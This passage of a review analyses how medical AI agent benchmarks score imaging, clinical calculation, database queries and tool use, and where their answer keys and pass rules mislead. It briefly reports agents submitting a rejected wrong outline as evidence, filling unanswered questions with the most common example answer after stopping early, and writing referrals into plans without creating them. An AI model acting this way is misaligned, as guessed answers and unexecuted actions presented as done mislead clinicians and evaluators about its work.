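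One lung case repeats the delegation problem from ClinicalAgent Bench. The outlining program placed the tumor within about 2 millimetres of its true centre. The agent discarded this result, picked a spot on the other side of the chest, and asked the program to outline whatever was there. It then submitted the new outline, which was more than 20 centimetres from the tumor, as evidence. The final score alone would suggest that the agent failed to see the tumor, but the log shows that it was given the right location and rejected it.

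### What the pass rates for scans and slides mean

HealthAgentBench gives agents more freedom, because its terminal lets them write their own image-processing code. Five of its nine categories involve images:

| Category (10 tasks each) | What a pass requires | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Marking tumor areas on a pathology slide | F1 of at least 0.90 over the squares of a grid | 9 (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5) |
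| Correcting a chest X-ray report | No significant error, according to at least three of five votes by a judge model | 6 (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Picking out the slides that contain tumor | Exactly the right set from eight slides | 6 (Sonnet 5.5) |
| Classifying abnormalities in a chest CT | Every label right | 3 (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol) |
| Answering questions on knee MRI scans | All six answers right, two for each of three patients | 2 (GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5) |

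The pass rules for slides and scans differ too much to conclude from pass rates that agents can read slides but not scans. Sonnet 5.5 passed on one slide with an F1 of 0.98, after marking seven squares too many and missing one of the 163 that contained tumor. Opus 5.5 failed on one CT despite getting five of six labels right. If an agent answered 76% of the MRI questions correctly, and its errors were independent, it would pass about 19% of the tasks (0.76 to the sixth power). Two passes out of ten are therefore compatible with an agent that gets about three-quarters of the answers right. That accuracy is too low for clinical use, but such an agent can still read much of what the scans show. Average accuracy per question is a better basis for comparing categories than the pass rate.

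HealthAgentBench's result for tumor areas also looks surprisingly good compared with MedFlowBench's. Both benchmarks use lymph-node slides from breast cancer patients, taken from two related public collections. In MedFlowBench, no model marked a point inside the tumor on more than 39% of the slides that contained one. In HealthAgentBench, two agents outlined the tumor almost completely on nine of the ten slides. These agents are newer, and the slides may be easier, since all contain tumor and the deposits cover at least about 20 squares. The freedom to write code probably helps as well. In runs described by Liu and colleagues, Sonnet 5.5 inspected enlarged crops, then built a map of the tumor from tissue color and the density of cell nuclei. MedFlowBench's fixed list of actions doesn't allow this.

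The agents scored low on the MRI tasks despite the effort they put in. An average MRI task took Opus 5.5 about 34 minutes and cost $14.57, compared with 11 minutes and $2.43 for a tumor-area task. Liu and colleagues report that the agents opened the scans, looked at suitable slices and often rechecked doubtful spots, but their answers still differed from the reference labels. This suggests that the agents have trouble recognising subtle abnormalities and combining evidence across slices.

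The team cautions that errors may come from how an agent displays images and keeps track of them, as well as from how well the model interprets them. The agent has to choose which range of numbers in a CT file to show as shades of grey, and a poor choice can hide a finding. In long sessions, older images drop out of the model's context. In one MRI run, Sonnet 5.5 described images it no longer had, then noted the mistake and reopened them. Some reference labels may also be wrong. The CT labels come from phrases in the original radiology reports, and no independent clinician has checked the disputed cases. The label that Opus 5.5 missed was a hiatal hernia (part of the stomach bulging into the chest), and either the agent or the report could be wrong.

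As a control, benchmark builders could have a radiologist pick and display the clearest slices from the same CT scans, then give these to the same agents with the same questions. If the agents then get the labels right, they mainly need help searching and displaying the scan. If they still get them wrong, and a second radiologist confirms the benchmark's labels, the agents are failing to recognise what the slices show.

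## Testing calculation and database queries

The numerical analysis dimension of ClinicalAgent Bench tests clinical calculation and the ability to turn a question into a database query. The calculation questions, such as estimating kidney function from a blood value, come from *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024). The query questions come from EHRSQL and two other datasets, which are based on the intensive-care databases MIMIC-III and eICU. MIMIC-III covers 38,597 patients at one Boston hospital, and eICU covers more than 200,000 admissions across the United States.

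Liao and colleagues average the four scores with equal weight, so calculation makes up only a quarter of the result. These are some of their 2024 scores:

| System | MedCalc-Bench | EHRSQL | MIMIC-III | eICU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 50.43 | 21.73 | 28.07 | 18.19 | 29.61 |
| Qwen2-72B agent without tools | 29.89 | 18.73 | 23.55 | 25.72 | 24.47 |
| Qwen2-72B agent with tools (ReAct) | 26.46 | 35.97 | 31.45 | 31.87 | 31.44 |
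| ReflecTool agent, Qwen2-72B | 36.01 | 47.43 | 33.96 | 36.39 | 38.45 |

All of these models are obsolete, but the table shows that the average is a poor guide to calculation ability. GPT-4o-mini and the ReAct agent have similar averages for numerical analysis, although GPT-4o-mini got nearly twice as many calculations right. The three query sets are also closely related, because Liao and colleagues took the MIMIC-III and eICU questions from the EHRSQL project's code. An agent that handles that style of question badly therefore loses points on all three.

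### One calculation and four ways to get it wrong

Before choosing a drug dose, doctors often estimate a patient's creatinine clearance, a measure of how fast the kidneys filter the blood. The Cockcroft-Gault formula gives it in millilitres per minute:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight in kg × sex factor / (72 × creatinine in mg/dL)

The sex factor is 1 for men and 0.85 for women. Take an invented patient, a 70-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.2 mg/dL:

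(140 − 70) × 60 × 0.85 / (72 × 1.2) = 3,570 / 86.4 = 41.3 mL/min

MedCalc-Bench accepts answers within 5% of the reference for this kind of calculation, so anything from 39.3 to 43.4 would pass. Each of the following mistakes would fail:

| Type of error | What the agent does | Result | Does a plain calculator prevent it? | Does a ready-made Cockcroft-Gault tool prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
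| Formula | Leaves out the sex factor | 48.6 | No | Yes |
| Extraction | Uses last year's creatinine of 0.9 | 55.1 | No | No |
| Unit | Enters her weight in pounds, 132, as kilograms | 90.9 | No | Only if the tool asks for the unit |
| Arithmetic | Works out 72 × 1.2 as 76.4 | 46.7 | Yes | Yes |

The unit error is probably the most dangerous here, because 90.9 looks like the result of a healthy patient.

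The calculator in ClinicalAgent Bench only evaluates the expression the agent writes, so an agent that forgets the sex factor gets 48.6, the correct result for the wrong formula. This may be why tools didn't help the ReAct agent with calculation. It scored 26.46 with them, and the same model scored 29.89 as an agent without them.

Khandekar and colleagues' own error analysis supports this. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step without a worked example, it got 62% of the items wrong. Wrong formulas or scoring rules accounted for 35 percentage points, extraction for 19 and arithmetic for only 8. With a worked example in the prompt, formula errors fell to 20 points but arithmetic errors rose to 16. The team counts only the earliest error in each answer, so a wrong formula hides any later arithmetic error. Arithmetic errors rose because fewer were hidden, not because GPT-4 had become worse at arithmetic.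 The team also has no separate category for unit errors, which anyone building a similar test should add.

Even with the correct formula, the answer can depend on which weight is entered. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a real MedCalc-Bench item about an 87-year-old man who weighs 48 kg. Doctors sometimes use the ideal weight for a patient's height instead of the actual weight, so the question states which one to use. This man is underweight, so the rule calls for his actual weight, and the answer is 25.2 mL/min. His ideal weight of 59.6 kg would give 31.3 mL/min, which is far outside the accepted margin.

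### What the 5% margin lets through

MedCalc-Bench covers 55 calculators from MDCalc, a website that many doctors use. 36 are equations, such as Cockcroft-Gault, and 19 are point scores, in which the agent checks a list of criteria and adds up the points. Answers that are laboratory values, physical measurements or doses must be within 5% of the correct value, while point scores and dates must match exactly.

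A margin makes sense for rounding, but it also accepts answers based on small misreadings. If the agent took the woman's age as 73, it would get 39.5 mL/min and pass. If a drug's dose changes at 40 mL/min, that misreading would put her on the wrong dose, and the benchmark would still record a success. Checking that the answer also falls on the correct side of the treatment threshold would catch this.

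Exact matching, by contrast, is too strict. Some point scores need up to 31 inputs, and one doubtful criterion is enough to fail the item. Exact matching also gives an answer that is one point off the same result as one that is ten points off.

### Errors in the answer key

To produce the reference answers, Khandekar and colleagues had GPT-4 extract the values from patient notes. Medical professionals checked the values, and code then computed the answers. Two later audits found that many of these answers were wrong.

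Ye and colleagues had five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro recompute the answers to all 1,047 test items using web search and Python, without showing them the original answers. The copies reached a stable answer on 887 items. Of these, 220 differed from the original by more than 5%, and another 66 had no computable answer. At least 27% of the test set is therefore probably wrong or unanswerable. In one item, the extraction step seems to have mixed up hemoglobin and albumin. Another requires a correction that applies to high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar is low.

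Three physicians then answered 50 of the most disputed items, one physician per item. They agreed with the new answer on 37 and with the original on 10. The team chose these items because the two answers differed, so the original key is much more accurate overall than 10 out of 50. The new answers also have errors, as they did not match the physician's on 13 of the 50.

The errors in the answer key lower models' scores. Four leading models from early 2026 scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original answers, and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the new ones. Part of that gain may be spurious, because a language model with similar tools produced most of the new answers and the tested models may share its mistakes.

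The other audit, Krohn-Grimberghe's *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026), checked the code of all 55 calculators against their medical sources and found more than 20 errors. Some would make an agent fail for a correct calculation. For example, a misspelt variable name, "liver_diease", meant patients with liver disease got no points for it in a common score of chronic illness. The conversion from fentanyl patches to an equivalent morphine dose used a factor of 0.13, where the current US guideline has 2.4.

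The benchmark's team has been releasing corrected versions since November 2025. ClinicalAgent Bench predates these corrections, so its calculation scores are based on the faulty answer key. The corrections were incomplete at first. Krohn-Grimberghe examined 58 answers that GPT-5.2 had apparently got wrong in the corrected version and found that the reference answer or the scoring was at fault in 19 of them.

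### Supplying the formula or the whole calculator

Doctors don't memorise most of these formulas, so Krohn-Grimberghe put the formula or scoring table in the prompt. This raised the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range Chinese model, from 51.9% to 81.5%. Krohn-Grimberghe concludes that the benchmark mostly measures memory for formulas and precise arithmetic. The paper attributes about 30 percentage points of the difficulty to recalling formulas, 5 to 13 to arithmetic, and only 3 to 5 to extracting values from the note.

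The general point is convincing, but the exact split depends on the model. GLM-4.7 gained about 50 points from the formulas on a sample of 275 items. GLM-4.6V could also run Python and may have used it in the baseline, which would have hidden some arithmetic errors.

In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, ready-made calculators. GPT-5.5 looked up the rules for each of the 55 calculators and wrote a program for it. Qwen3-8B then read each patient note and filled in the inputs, and the program calculated the answer. This combination got 86.73% right on the corrected benchmark, compared with 69.46% for Qwen3-8B when the team trained it to give the answer directly.

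Of the 146 remaining errors, 80 came from wrong inputs and 66 from the programs. In one case, the program searched drug names for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone". It therefore treated hydrocortisone as the weaker drug cortisone and converted the dose to 4.89 mg of dexamethasone instead of 6.03 mg. This program would make the same mistake for every patient on hydrocortisone, whereas a model makes arithmetic slips occasionally. Benchmark builders who supply calculators need to test them first. When Zhong and colleagues ran the programs with correct inputs, 94.91% of the answers were right. The figure was 74.45% for programs that GPT-5.5 wrote without looking up the rules or repairing its errors.

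The input errors often involve medical judgment. One example is a HEART score, which estimates the risk of a serious heart problem in a patient with chest pain. High cholesterol is not listed in the patient's note, but the patient takes atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. In the reference answer, the drug counts as evidence of high cholesterol, and the score is 5. The small model did not count high cholesterol and got 4. The reference answer is debatable because this patient has diabetes, and doctors often prescribe such drugs to people with diabetes whatever their cholesterol level.

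Zhong and colleagues used new patients in their tests but no new calculators. *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (2025) offers a broader collection of more than 700 calculation tasks, which would help address this limitation.

Krohn-Grimberghe recommends scoring the extracted values separately from the final answer. Builders can learn more by running each item in three forms: with the note alone, with the note and the formula, and with the formula and the correct values. The gap between the first two scores shows how many points the agent loses by not knowing the formula, and the gap between the last two shows how many it loses through errors in reading the note.

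### From a question to a query

SQL is the standard language for querying databases. A single SQL query can link several tables and calculate a result, work that an agent using FHIR would mostly have to do itself. Suppose a pharmacist asks, "What is the lowest potassium that patient 712 has had during this stay?" In a simplified, invented database, a table called *stays* lists hospital stays:

| patient | stay | admitted | discharged |
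|---|---|---|---|
| 712 | 31 | 2 March | 9 March |
| 712 | 48 | 10 June | |

Another table, *labs*, lists test results:

| stay | test | value | date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | potassium | 2.9 | 3 March |
| 48 | potassium | 3.6 | 10 June |
| 48 | sodium | 138 | 11 June |
| 48 | potassium | 3.2 | 12 June |

The agent has to write something like this:

```sql
SELECT MIN(labs.value)
FROM labs JOIN stays ON labs.stay = stays.stay
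WHERE stays.patient = 712
  AND stays.discharged IS NULL
  AND labs.test = 'potassium';
```

The second line links each result to its stay. The conditions keep only potassium results from the stay that has no discharge date, and MIN returns the lowest, 3.2. If the agent leaves out the discharge condition, it gets 2.9, the value from March.

Many different queries can correctly answer the same question, so comparing their wording with a reference query would mark some correct ones wrong. Scoring by execution avoids this by running the agent's query and the reference query on the same database and comparing the results. A query that sorts the values and takes the smallest also returns 3.2, so it rightly passes.

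However, a wrong query can pass by luck. An agent that asked for the latest potassium instead of the lowest would also get 3.2, because the latest result here is also the lowest. Running both queries on a second copy of the database with different values would catch most of these errors. If the copy had a later potassium of 3.5, for example, the wrong query would return 3.5, while the right one would still return 3.2.

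In ClinicalAgent Bench, the agent writes its request in plain language and a tool converts it into SQL. If the database returns an error, the tool can retry, up to three attempts in total. This helps with a misspelt column name, but a query that omits the discharge condition runs without an error and returns the wrong number. Solved examples seem to help more. On a sample of 200 EHRSQL questions, a memory of earlier successful cases raised the agent's score from 31.87 to 44.00.

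### Calculating from raw records

Real requests often require both calculation and database queries, and the clinical calculation tasks in HealthAgentBench combine them. Liu and colleagues give the agent a database of raw hospital and intensive-care records and 51 questions, whose answers may be a single value, a comparison or a change over time. The agent also gets 1,020 solved examples from other patients, which it can use to check its formulas, units and time windows, so remembering formulas matters less than in MedCalc-Bench.

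Each agent answered the questions once in five separate groups and once all together:

| Agent | Correct in separate groups (of 51) | Correct all together (of 51) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 51 | 51 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 50 | 51 |
| Opus 5 | 48 | 27 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47 | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 37 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40 | 43 |

Most of Opus 5's errors on the combined task came from stopping early. It used only 14 of its 60 minutes and worked out 27 answers, 25 of them correctly. For the other 24 questions it entered the most common answer from the solved examples, which was right twice. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 divided the calculations among several subagents, or helpers. The combined task therefore tests planning and persistence as well as numerical skill, and the separate groups are needed to distinguish these abilities. The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

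One wrong answer fails a task, so the pass rate doesn't show how many questions a model answered correctly. GPT-6 Sol answered about 80% of the questions correctly but passed none of the six tasks. The reference answers could also contain the kinds of error that the audits found in MedCalc-Bench, because code computes them according to the dataset's own conventions and no clinician has independently reviewed them.

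### Searching for errors without a question

In the data-auditing tasks, the agent must find errors planted among more than 800,000 rows without being told which values to check. The errors include doses with a shifted decimal point, records that contradict each other, and patients whose recorded details conflict with the rest of the file. The largest version contains 69 planted errors. To pass, the agent must find every planted error, and at least 10% of the rows it flags must be real errors.

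Opus 5.5 found all 69 errors and flagged 156 rows, about 79% of them correctly. Sonnet 5.5 was just as precise but found only 58 errors. Ten of the 11 it missed were shifted decimal points in prescriptions, which can give a patient ten times the intended dose. It had checked prescriptions less systematically than measurements, units and patient details.

Sonnet 5.5 passed nearly all the calculation tasks but only one audit, and Opus 5.5 passed every calculation task but only half of the audits. An audit requires the agent to think of every place where an error could be, without a specific question to guide its search. A single "numerical analysis" score for both kinds of task would mislead a hospital that wanted help cleaning its records.

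The pass rule is also stricter about missed errors than about false alarms. An agent fails if it misses one error in 69, but it can pass with nine false alarms for every real error. Liu and colleagues allow this many false alarms because the original database may contain errors of its own. Hospital staff would probably stop reading a list with that many false alarms, so builders should report precision too.

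### Predictions with a moving pass mark

HealthAgentBench also has 11 tasks in which the agent builds a statistical model. In six of them, the agent trains the model on past records to predict which patients will receive a new diagnosis, such as hypertension or pancreatic cancer, within a year of leaving hospital. The measure is AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who gets the diagnosis than to one who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

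To pass, the agent has to match a baseline that counts the events in each patient's record and feeds the counts to a standard machine-learning method. Sonnet 5.5 passed on hypertension with an AUROC of 0.746 against the baseline's 0.673, but failed on pancreatic cancer with 0.898 against 0.920. Its pancreatic cancer model ranked patients much better than its hypertension model, so a pass doesn't show whether a prediction is good enough to use.

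In the other five tasks, the agent predicts how long cancer patients will live. It must beat two common methods, Cox regression and a random survival forest, on three measures. All 30 submissions from the six agents ranked patients by survival more accurately than both methods. Five failed, all on the Brier score, which measures how far the predicted chances of survival are from what actually happened over time.

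Every agent passed at least seven of the 11 prediction tasks, which is good evidence that agents can do routine modelling without help. It is weaker evidence that they can replace a statistician, because the survival baselines use fixed settings, whereas the agents had an hour to try several models and tune them. Liu and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how accurate predictions from these records could be, so even a large lead over the baseline does not show how much room for improvement remains.

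## Testing tool use

Most of the tests so far score an agent's answer, whatever tools it used. A test of tool use also checks whether the agent picks a suitable tool, gives it the right arguments and uses the result properly.

### An agent as a series of actions

Liao and colleagues describe the process formally. A task X consists of an instruction and its inputs, such as a file or an image. At each step the agent takes one action, *a*, from a fixed set. Most actions call an outside tool. Three don't: Plan, Think and Finish, the last of which hands in the answer. Every action takes arguments and returns an observation, *o*, which for Plan and Think is simply "OK". After step *i* the agent has a history:

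cᵢ = {a₀, o₀, a₁, o₁, …, aᵢ, oᵢ}

The model, written π, then chooses the next action on the basis of this history and the task:

aᵢ₊₁ ~ π(a | cᵢ, X)

In the request about Maria Keller's potassium, the agent searches for her by name and date of birth (a₀) and gets her record number (o₀), which it needs for its next action (a₁).

Only the history changes in this description, which is enough for ClinicalAgent Bench because its tools only return information. *PhysicianBench* adds the state of the record system, *s*, where the next state depends on the current state and the agent's action: sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ). Orders change the state, but searches do not. The agent sees only the parts of the state that its searches return. A scorer can therefore check the calls, the final answer or the final state, and the benchmarks below differ mainly in which of these they use.

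### The toolbox of ClinicalAgent Bench

Liao and colleagues count 15 tools, but three of them are Plan, Think and Finish. The other 12 fall under four of the five dimensions:

| Dimension | Tool | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and reasoning | Google Search | Returns the titles and summaries of the first ten results |
| | MedRAG | Searches research abstracts, textbooks and a clinical reference work |
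| | DrugBank | Looks up a drug's uses, dosages and other details |
| | UMLS | Defines a medical term and lists related ones |
| Multimodal input | HuatuoGPT-Vision, MiniCPM | Answer questions about an image |
| | MedCaptioner | Describes an image |
| Numerical analysis | Calculator | Evaluates an expression |
| | SQLCoder | Turns a request into a database query and runs it |
| | DBManual | Explains the database's tables and columns |
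| Data understanding | SpaCy | Extracts medical terms from a text |
| | LongDocRAG | Searches uploaded files |

The trustworthiness dimension has no tools of its own. An agent may use tools from other dimensions, and sometimes should. To answer a knowledge question, it could extract the key terms with SpaCy and then look them up in UMLS.

The team's own agent, ReflecTool, learns to use these tools from a small set of practice tasks. It attempts a task, compares its result with the correct answer, writes a suggestion for improvement and tries again. If the second attempt succeeds, it stores the steps it took and notes what it did better with each tool. On a new task, it retrieves similar stored cases. Before each action, it consults its notes on the tool. One version then refines the action, and another selects the best of several candidates. On 200 questions from each of five datasets, the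 selecting version averaged 60.28, compared with 52.37 for an agent with neither stored cases nor notes. Stored cases alone gave 54.86 and notes alone 53.24, so most of the gain came from combining them. Liao and colleagues warn that the agent may have reached the right answer in a stored case through faulty steps, which it would then copy.

### What a tool-selection error rate leaves out

To show that ReflecTool chooses tools better, the team counted tool-selection errors:

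| Agent | Tasks with at least one selection error | Average score on the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 4.03% | 53.31 |
| Reflexion | 1.67% | 56.37 |
| CRITIC | 0.33% | 52.35 |
| ReflecTool, refining | 0.15% | 59.43 |
| ReflecTool, selecting | 0.08% | 59.66 |

The fall from 4.03% to 0.08% is less impressive than it looks, because the measure covers only calls that cannot work: using an image tool without an image, a database tool without a database, or the file search without a file. The first could hardly occur, because the team removed the image tools from all tasks without images to save computer memory. A few lines of code in the harness could have prevented the other two in the same way, by hiding the database tools and the file search when there was nothing to search.

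An agent can also avoid these errors by calling few tools. CRITIC, which often called few, had about a twelfth of ReAct's error rate but a slightly lower score on the benchmark. The error rate doesn't count missing calls, poor choices between two tools that both work, or wrong arguments.

The question about small liver cancers shows how much the result of a tool call depends on its argument, in this case the search query. Reflexion and ReflecTool both chose the right tool, MedRAG, and began with the same query, "prognosis of well differentiated small hepatocellular carcinoma", which returned nothing useful. Reflexion then stopped searching and guessed, while ReflecTool added "clinically early cancer" to the query and found the source article.

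Both agents made the same first query, but only ReflecTool recognised that the result was poor and tried again. Liao and colleagues nevertheless present the case as one of wrong arguments. A test that scored only the first call would rate the two agents equally. To capture the difference, benchmark builders need to score what an agent does after a call fails, for example by counting how often it recovers.

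### Questions that don't name the tools

*MedCTA* (Ashraf, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) scores the arguments the agent gives each tool as well as its choice of tool. The benchmark has 107 tasks on medical images, including scans, pathology slides, charts and scanned reports. The agent has five tools: a text reader for images, a tool that describes the whole image, one that describes a marked region, a web search and a calculator. The web search returns stored results so that later runs are comparable.

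The team began with questions from existing image datasets. Most of these questions need only one look at the image, so a language model rewrote each as a task with several steps. For example, "What is the size of the mass?" became an instruction to check for measurement labels with the text reader, estimate the dimensions and summarise them. These rewrites told the agent which steps to take, so annotators revised them to state only the goal. Clinicians then checked that each question made medical sense and had a stable answer.

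The final version asks whether any measurement labels are visible, how big the mass is and which part of the abdomen it is in. It no longer names a tool, although the mention of labels still hints at one. Other questions changed little. For example, "What type of thrombosis is shown in the image?" became "Based on the CT image, what type of venous thrombosis is present?"

Each task also has a hidden reference trajectory of two to four tool calls. A language model drafted it, technical annotators ran it and removed unnecessary steps, and clinicians reviewed the reasoning. The benchmark took 321 hours of human work, or three hours per task.

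The reviewers caught real problems in the draft trajectories. One draft inferred laboratory methods from labels such as "H&E" and "CK-18" on a chart comparing ways of detecting cancer in lymph nodes. The reviewers added a web search because the chart doesn't name the methods. The search makes the reasoning easier to check, but a pathologist wouldn't need it. A model that knows the methods and skips the search loses points for tool use.

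At least one published example still looks wrong. The reference answer for an MRI scan of the neck is a coronal view, a slice seen from the front, but the reference trajectory describes the airway as round. The airway runs down the neck, so a round outline normally means a horizontal slice. Either the description or the answer is probably wrong.

The team scores each agent with eight metrics. For the first four, the agent receives the reference steps so far, and the scorer compares its next step with the next reference step.

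| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Instruction accuracy | Whether the agent's message follows the required format |
| Tool accuracy | Whether the agent picks the reference tool or an accepted equivalent |
| Argument accuracy | Full credit if the required fields and clinically relevant values match; half if the call works despite harmless differences; otherwise none |
| Summary accuracy | Whether the agent draws the expected conclusion from the evidence so far |
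| Clinical faithfulness | Whether the reasoning follows a sensible clinical order and the evidence supports it |
| Context integration | Whether the agent uses the relevant evidence from its tools and inputs |
| Semantic completeness | Whether the agent covers every finding the answer requires |
| Goal accuracy | Whether the final answer matches one that clinicians accept |

A language model judges faithfulness, integration and completeness. These are the results in percent for five of the 18 models:

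| Model | Instruction accuracy | Tool accuracy | Argument accuracy | Goal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 35.27 | 23.46 | 12.61 | 31.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.78 | 8.80 | 0.59 | 31.32 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.36 | 6.74 | 3.23 | 28.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.93 | 10.56 | 7.04 | 27.80 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.20 | 14.37 | 13.78 | 21.64 |

GPT-5.4 had the highest goal accuracy of the 18 models, at 31.54%. The step scores were a poor guide to which models got the answer right. GPT-5.4-mini rarely produced a valid step, but its goal accuracy was within about 3 percentage points of GPT-5.4's. Qwen3.5-9B scored highest on format and arguments but had the lowest goal accuracy in the table.

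No model completed any task with a fully correct trajectory. In about 2,000 runs, agents called exactly the reference tools in the right order only five times, and none of those runs ended with the right answer. Agents made fewer calls than the reference in 99.2% of runs. Formatting or interface errors occurred in 64.2% of runs, so the harness may account for part of the low scores. A clinician who rated 144 runs gave the agents' reasoning an average of 28.5 out of 100, which suggests that the judge model wasn't simply too strict.

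GPT-5.4 made both a formatting error and a medical error on the thrombosis question. The scan shows clots in two abdominal veins. The model added a comment to the arguments of its first tool call, which made the call invalid. That comment already described the image as a chest scan, and the model later answered "pulmonary embolism", a clot in the lung. Fixing the format alone might not have produced the right answer.

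### Supplying the right tool, or none

Ashraf and colleagues also ran some models with the correct next tool supplied at each step, so the model only had to write the arguments and the answer. In a separate test, models looked at the image and answered without tools. A dash means the team gives no result for that combination.

| Model | Chooses its own tools | Gets the right next tool | Has no tools |
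|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 31.54% | 49.50% | 60.74% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.32% | 66.40% | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.64% | 49.50% | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.08% | – | 47.65% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.87% | – | 30.84% |

The team concludes that models have much of the necessary medical ability but can't yet manage the tools. The large gains from supplying the right tool support this. However, GPT-5.4 did best with no tools at all, scoring 11 points higher than with the right ones (last column), which suggests another explanation for that model.

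MedCTA's tasks are designed to require tools without naming them, yet GPT-5.4 solved about 61% of them without tools. A model that reads images well gains little from a tool that turns an image into a short description, which may omit details. Such a model can do better by answering directly, but the step metrics give it no credit for the calls it skips. MedCTA is therefore more useful for finding out why a tool-using agent fails than for judging whether an agent should use these tools.

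Builders can avoid this problem by first running every candidate task without tools and keeping only those that strong models fail. They can also choose tasks that require information a model can't get without the tool, such as a patient's latest potassium result.

### Short tasks in a record system

MedAgentBench takes this second approach. Two internal medicine specialists wrote its 300 tasks, which use the records of 100 real patients with identifying details removed. The records cover five years of test results, vital signs, procedures, diagnoses and medication orders. In some tasks, as in the potassium example, the agent should place an order only if a result crosses a threshold.

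In the first MedAgentBench results, which Stanford HAI also published, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 scored highest at 69.67%, and the best open model, DeepSeek-V3, scored 62.67%. Both models are long out of date. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, a second version of MedAgentBench adds 300 new multi-step tasks to test whether agents can handle unfamiliar workflows.

The original 300 tasks come from only ten templates, with about 30 tasks each. An agent that misunderstands one template can therefore lose about ten percentage points, and a developer who fixes that misunderstanding can raise the score by the same amount without making the agent better at anything else. Reporting results by template would show this.

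Jiang and colleagues checked the content of write requests by rule but didn't carry the requests out. They could therefore check whether an agent had composed the right order, but not whether a working record system would have accepted it. The agent also couldn't look up its order afterwards to confirm that it had arrived, as would be sensible in a hospital.

### Long tasks with checks along the way

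*PhysicianBench* executes the orders an agent places. Its 100 tasks come from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor sends a question to a specialist, who reviews the record and replies with advice. The developers started with 185 cases and kept those that needed at least two steps of reasoning and several kinds of data. They altered dates, values and personal details to protect patients, and 11 physicians checked that each task still made medical sense.

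The agent has 14 tools. Nine search the record, four create something in it (a medication order, a request for a test or referral, an appointment or a message), and one saves documents such as a care plan. A task takes 27 tool calls on average. The developers sort the tasks into four types:

| Type of task | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting results and images | 13 | 46.2% | 43.6% |
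| Prescribing medication | 26 | 41.0% | 28.2% |
| Planning treatment | 27 | 40.7% | 21.0% |
| Investigating a problem and judging risk | 34 | 54.9% | 38.2% |
| All | 100 | 46.3% | 31.7% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 performed best of the 12 models. The best open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, completed 18.7% of the tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro completed only 6.0%. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now.

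Each task has several checkpoints, 670 in total, and the agent must pass all of them. The checkpoints cover data retrieval, clinical reasoning, actions and documentation. The developers use three kinds of grader:

- For an action, a script searches the record system after the run. If the task calls for a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, the script looks for an order with the right drug, dose range and frequency. It ignores anything older than the task, so an existing prescription doesn't count.
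- For a calculated value, such as a stroke risk score, a script works out the correct result from the record. A language model finds the agent's figure in its written note, and the script compares the two.
- For reasoning and documentation, a language model applies a detailed rubric and gives a pass, a partial pass or a fail.

Every run starts with a fresh copy of the record system, so an order from one run can't affect the next. A script that checks only for the right order will miss a harmful second order, so builders should also compare the record before and after the run and examine every change the task didn't call for.

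The all-or-nothing rule magnifies small differences, as it does for the MRI tasks in HealthAgentBench. With 6.7 independent checkpoints per task, an agent that passes 89% of checkpoints would complete about 46% of tasks, and one that passes 84% would complete about 31%. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 could therefore come from a difference of only 5 percentage points in their checkpoint pass rates.

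The developers compared the two models' runs and found that their medical reasoning was similar but that they differed in how carefully they used the data. For instance, Opus 4.6 described one patient as not taking an acid-reducing drug, although the record listed pantoprazole. GPT-5.5 made 41.9 tool calls per task and Opus 4.6 made 25.2. More calls don't guarantee a better result, since Kimi K2.6 made 42.4 and completed only 17.0% of the tasks.

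### Where the long tasks go wrong

On average across models, 50.4% of the failed checkpoints concerned clinical reasoning, 18.8% actions, 18.4% documentation and 12.4% data retrieval. The developers conclude that reasoning is the main bottleneck, ahead of the mechanics of tool use. But these are shares of all failures, so they depend partly on how many checkpoints of each type the benchmark contains. If half of the checkpoints tested reasoning, an agent equally weak at everything would still have half of its failures in reasoning. The failure rate within each type would better show what needs fixing.

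One mistake can also make an agent fail several checkpoints. In a case the developers describe, Opus 4.6 had to review the treatment of a 69-year-old woman whose adrenal glands made too little cortisol because of long-term steroid eye drops and opioids. The agent retrieved the relevant data, but it took a high level of the hormone renin as a sign of Addison's disease, in which the glands themselves are damaged. It recommended fludrocortisone, a drug she didn't need, which can raise blood pressure and lower potassium. It then repeated the wrong diagnosis in the final document, which counted as a documentation failure too.

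In the same run, the agent wrote in its plan that the patient needed an urgent referral to a cardiologist, but it never created the referral. Writing the right action in the note without carrying it out in the record system was the most common kind of action failure for both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6. A doctor or scorer who read only the plan might assume that the referral had been created.

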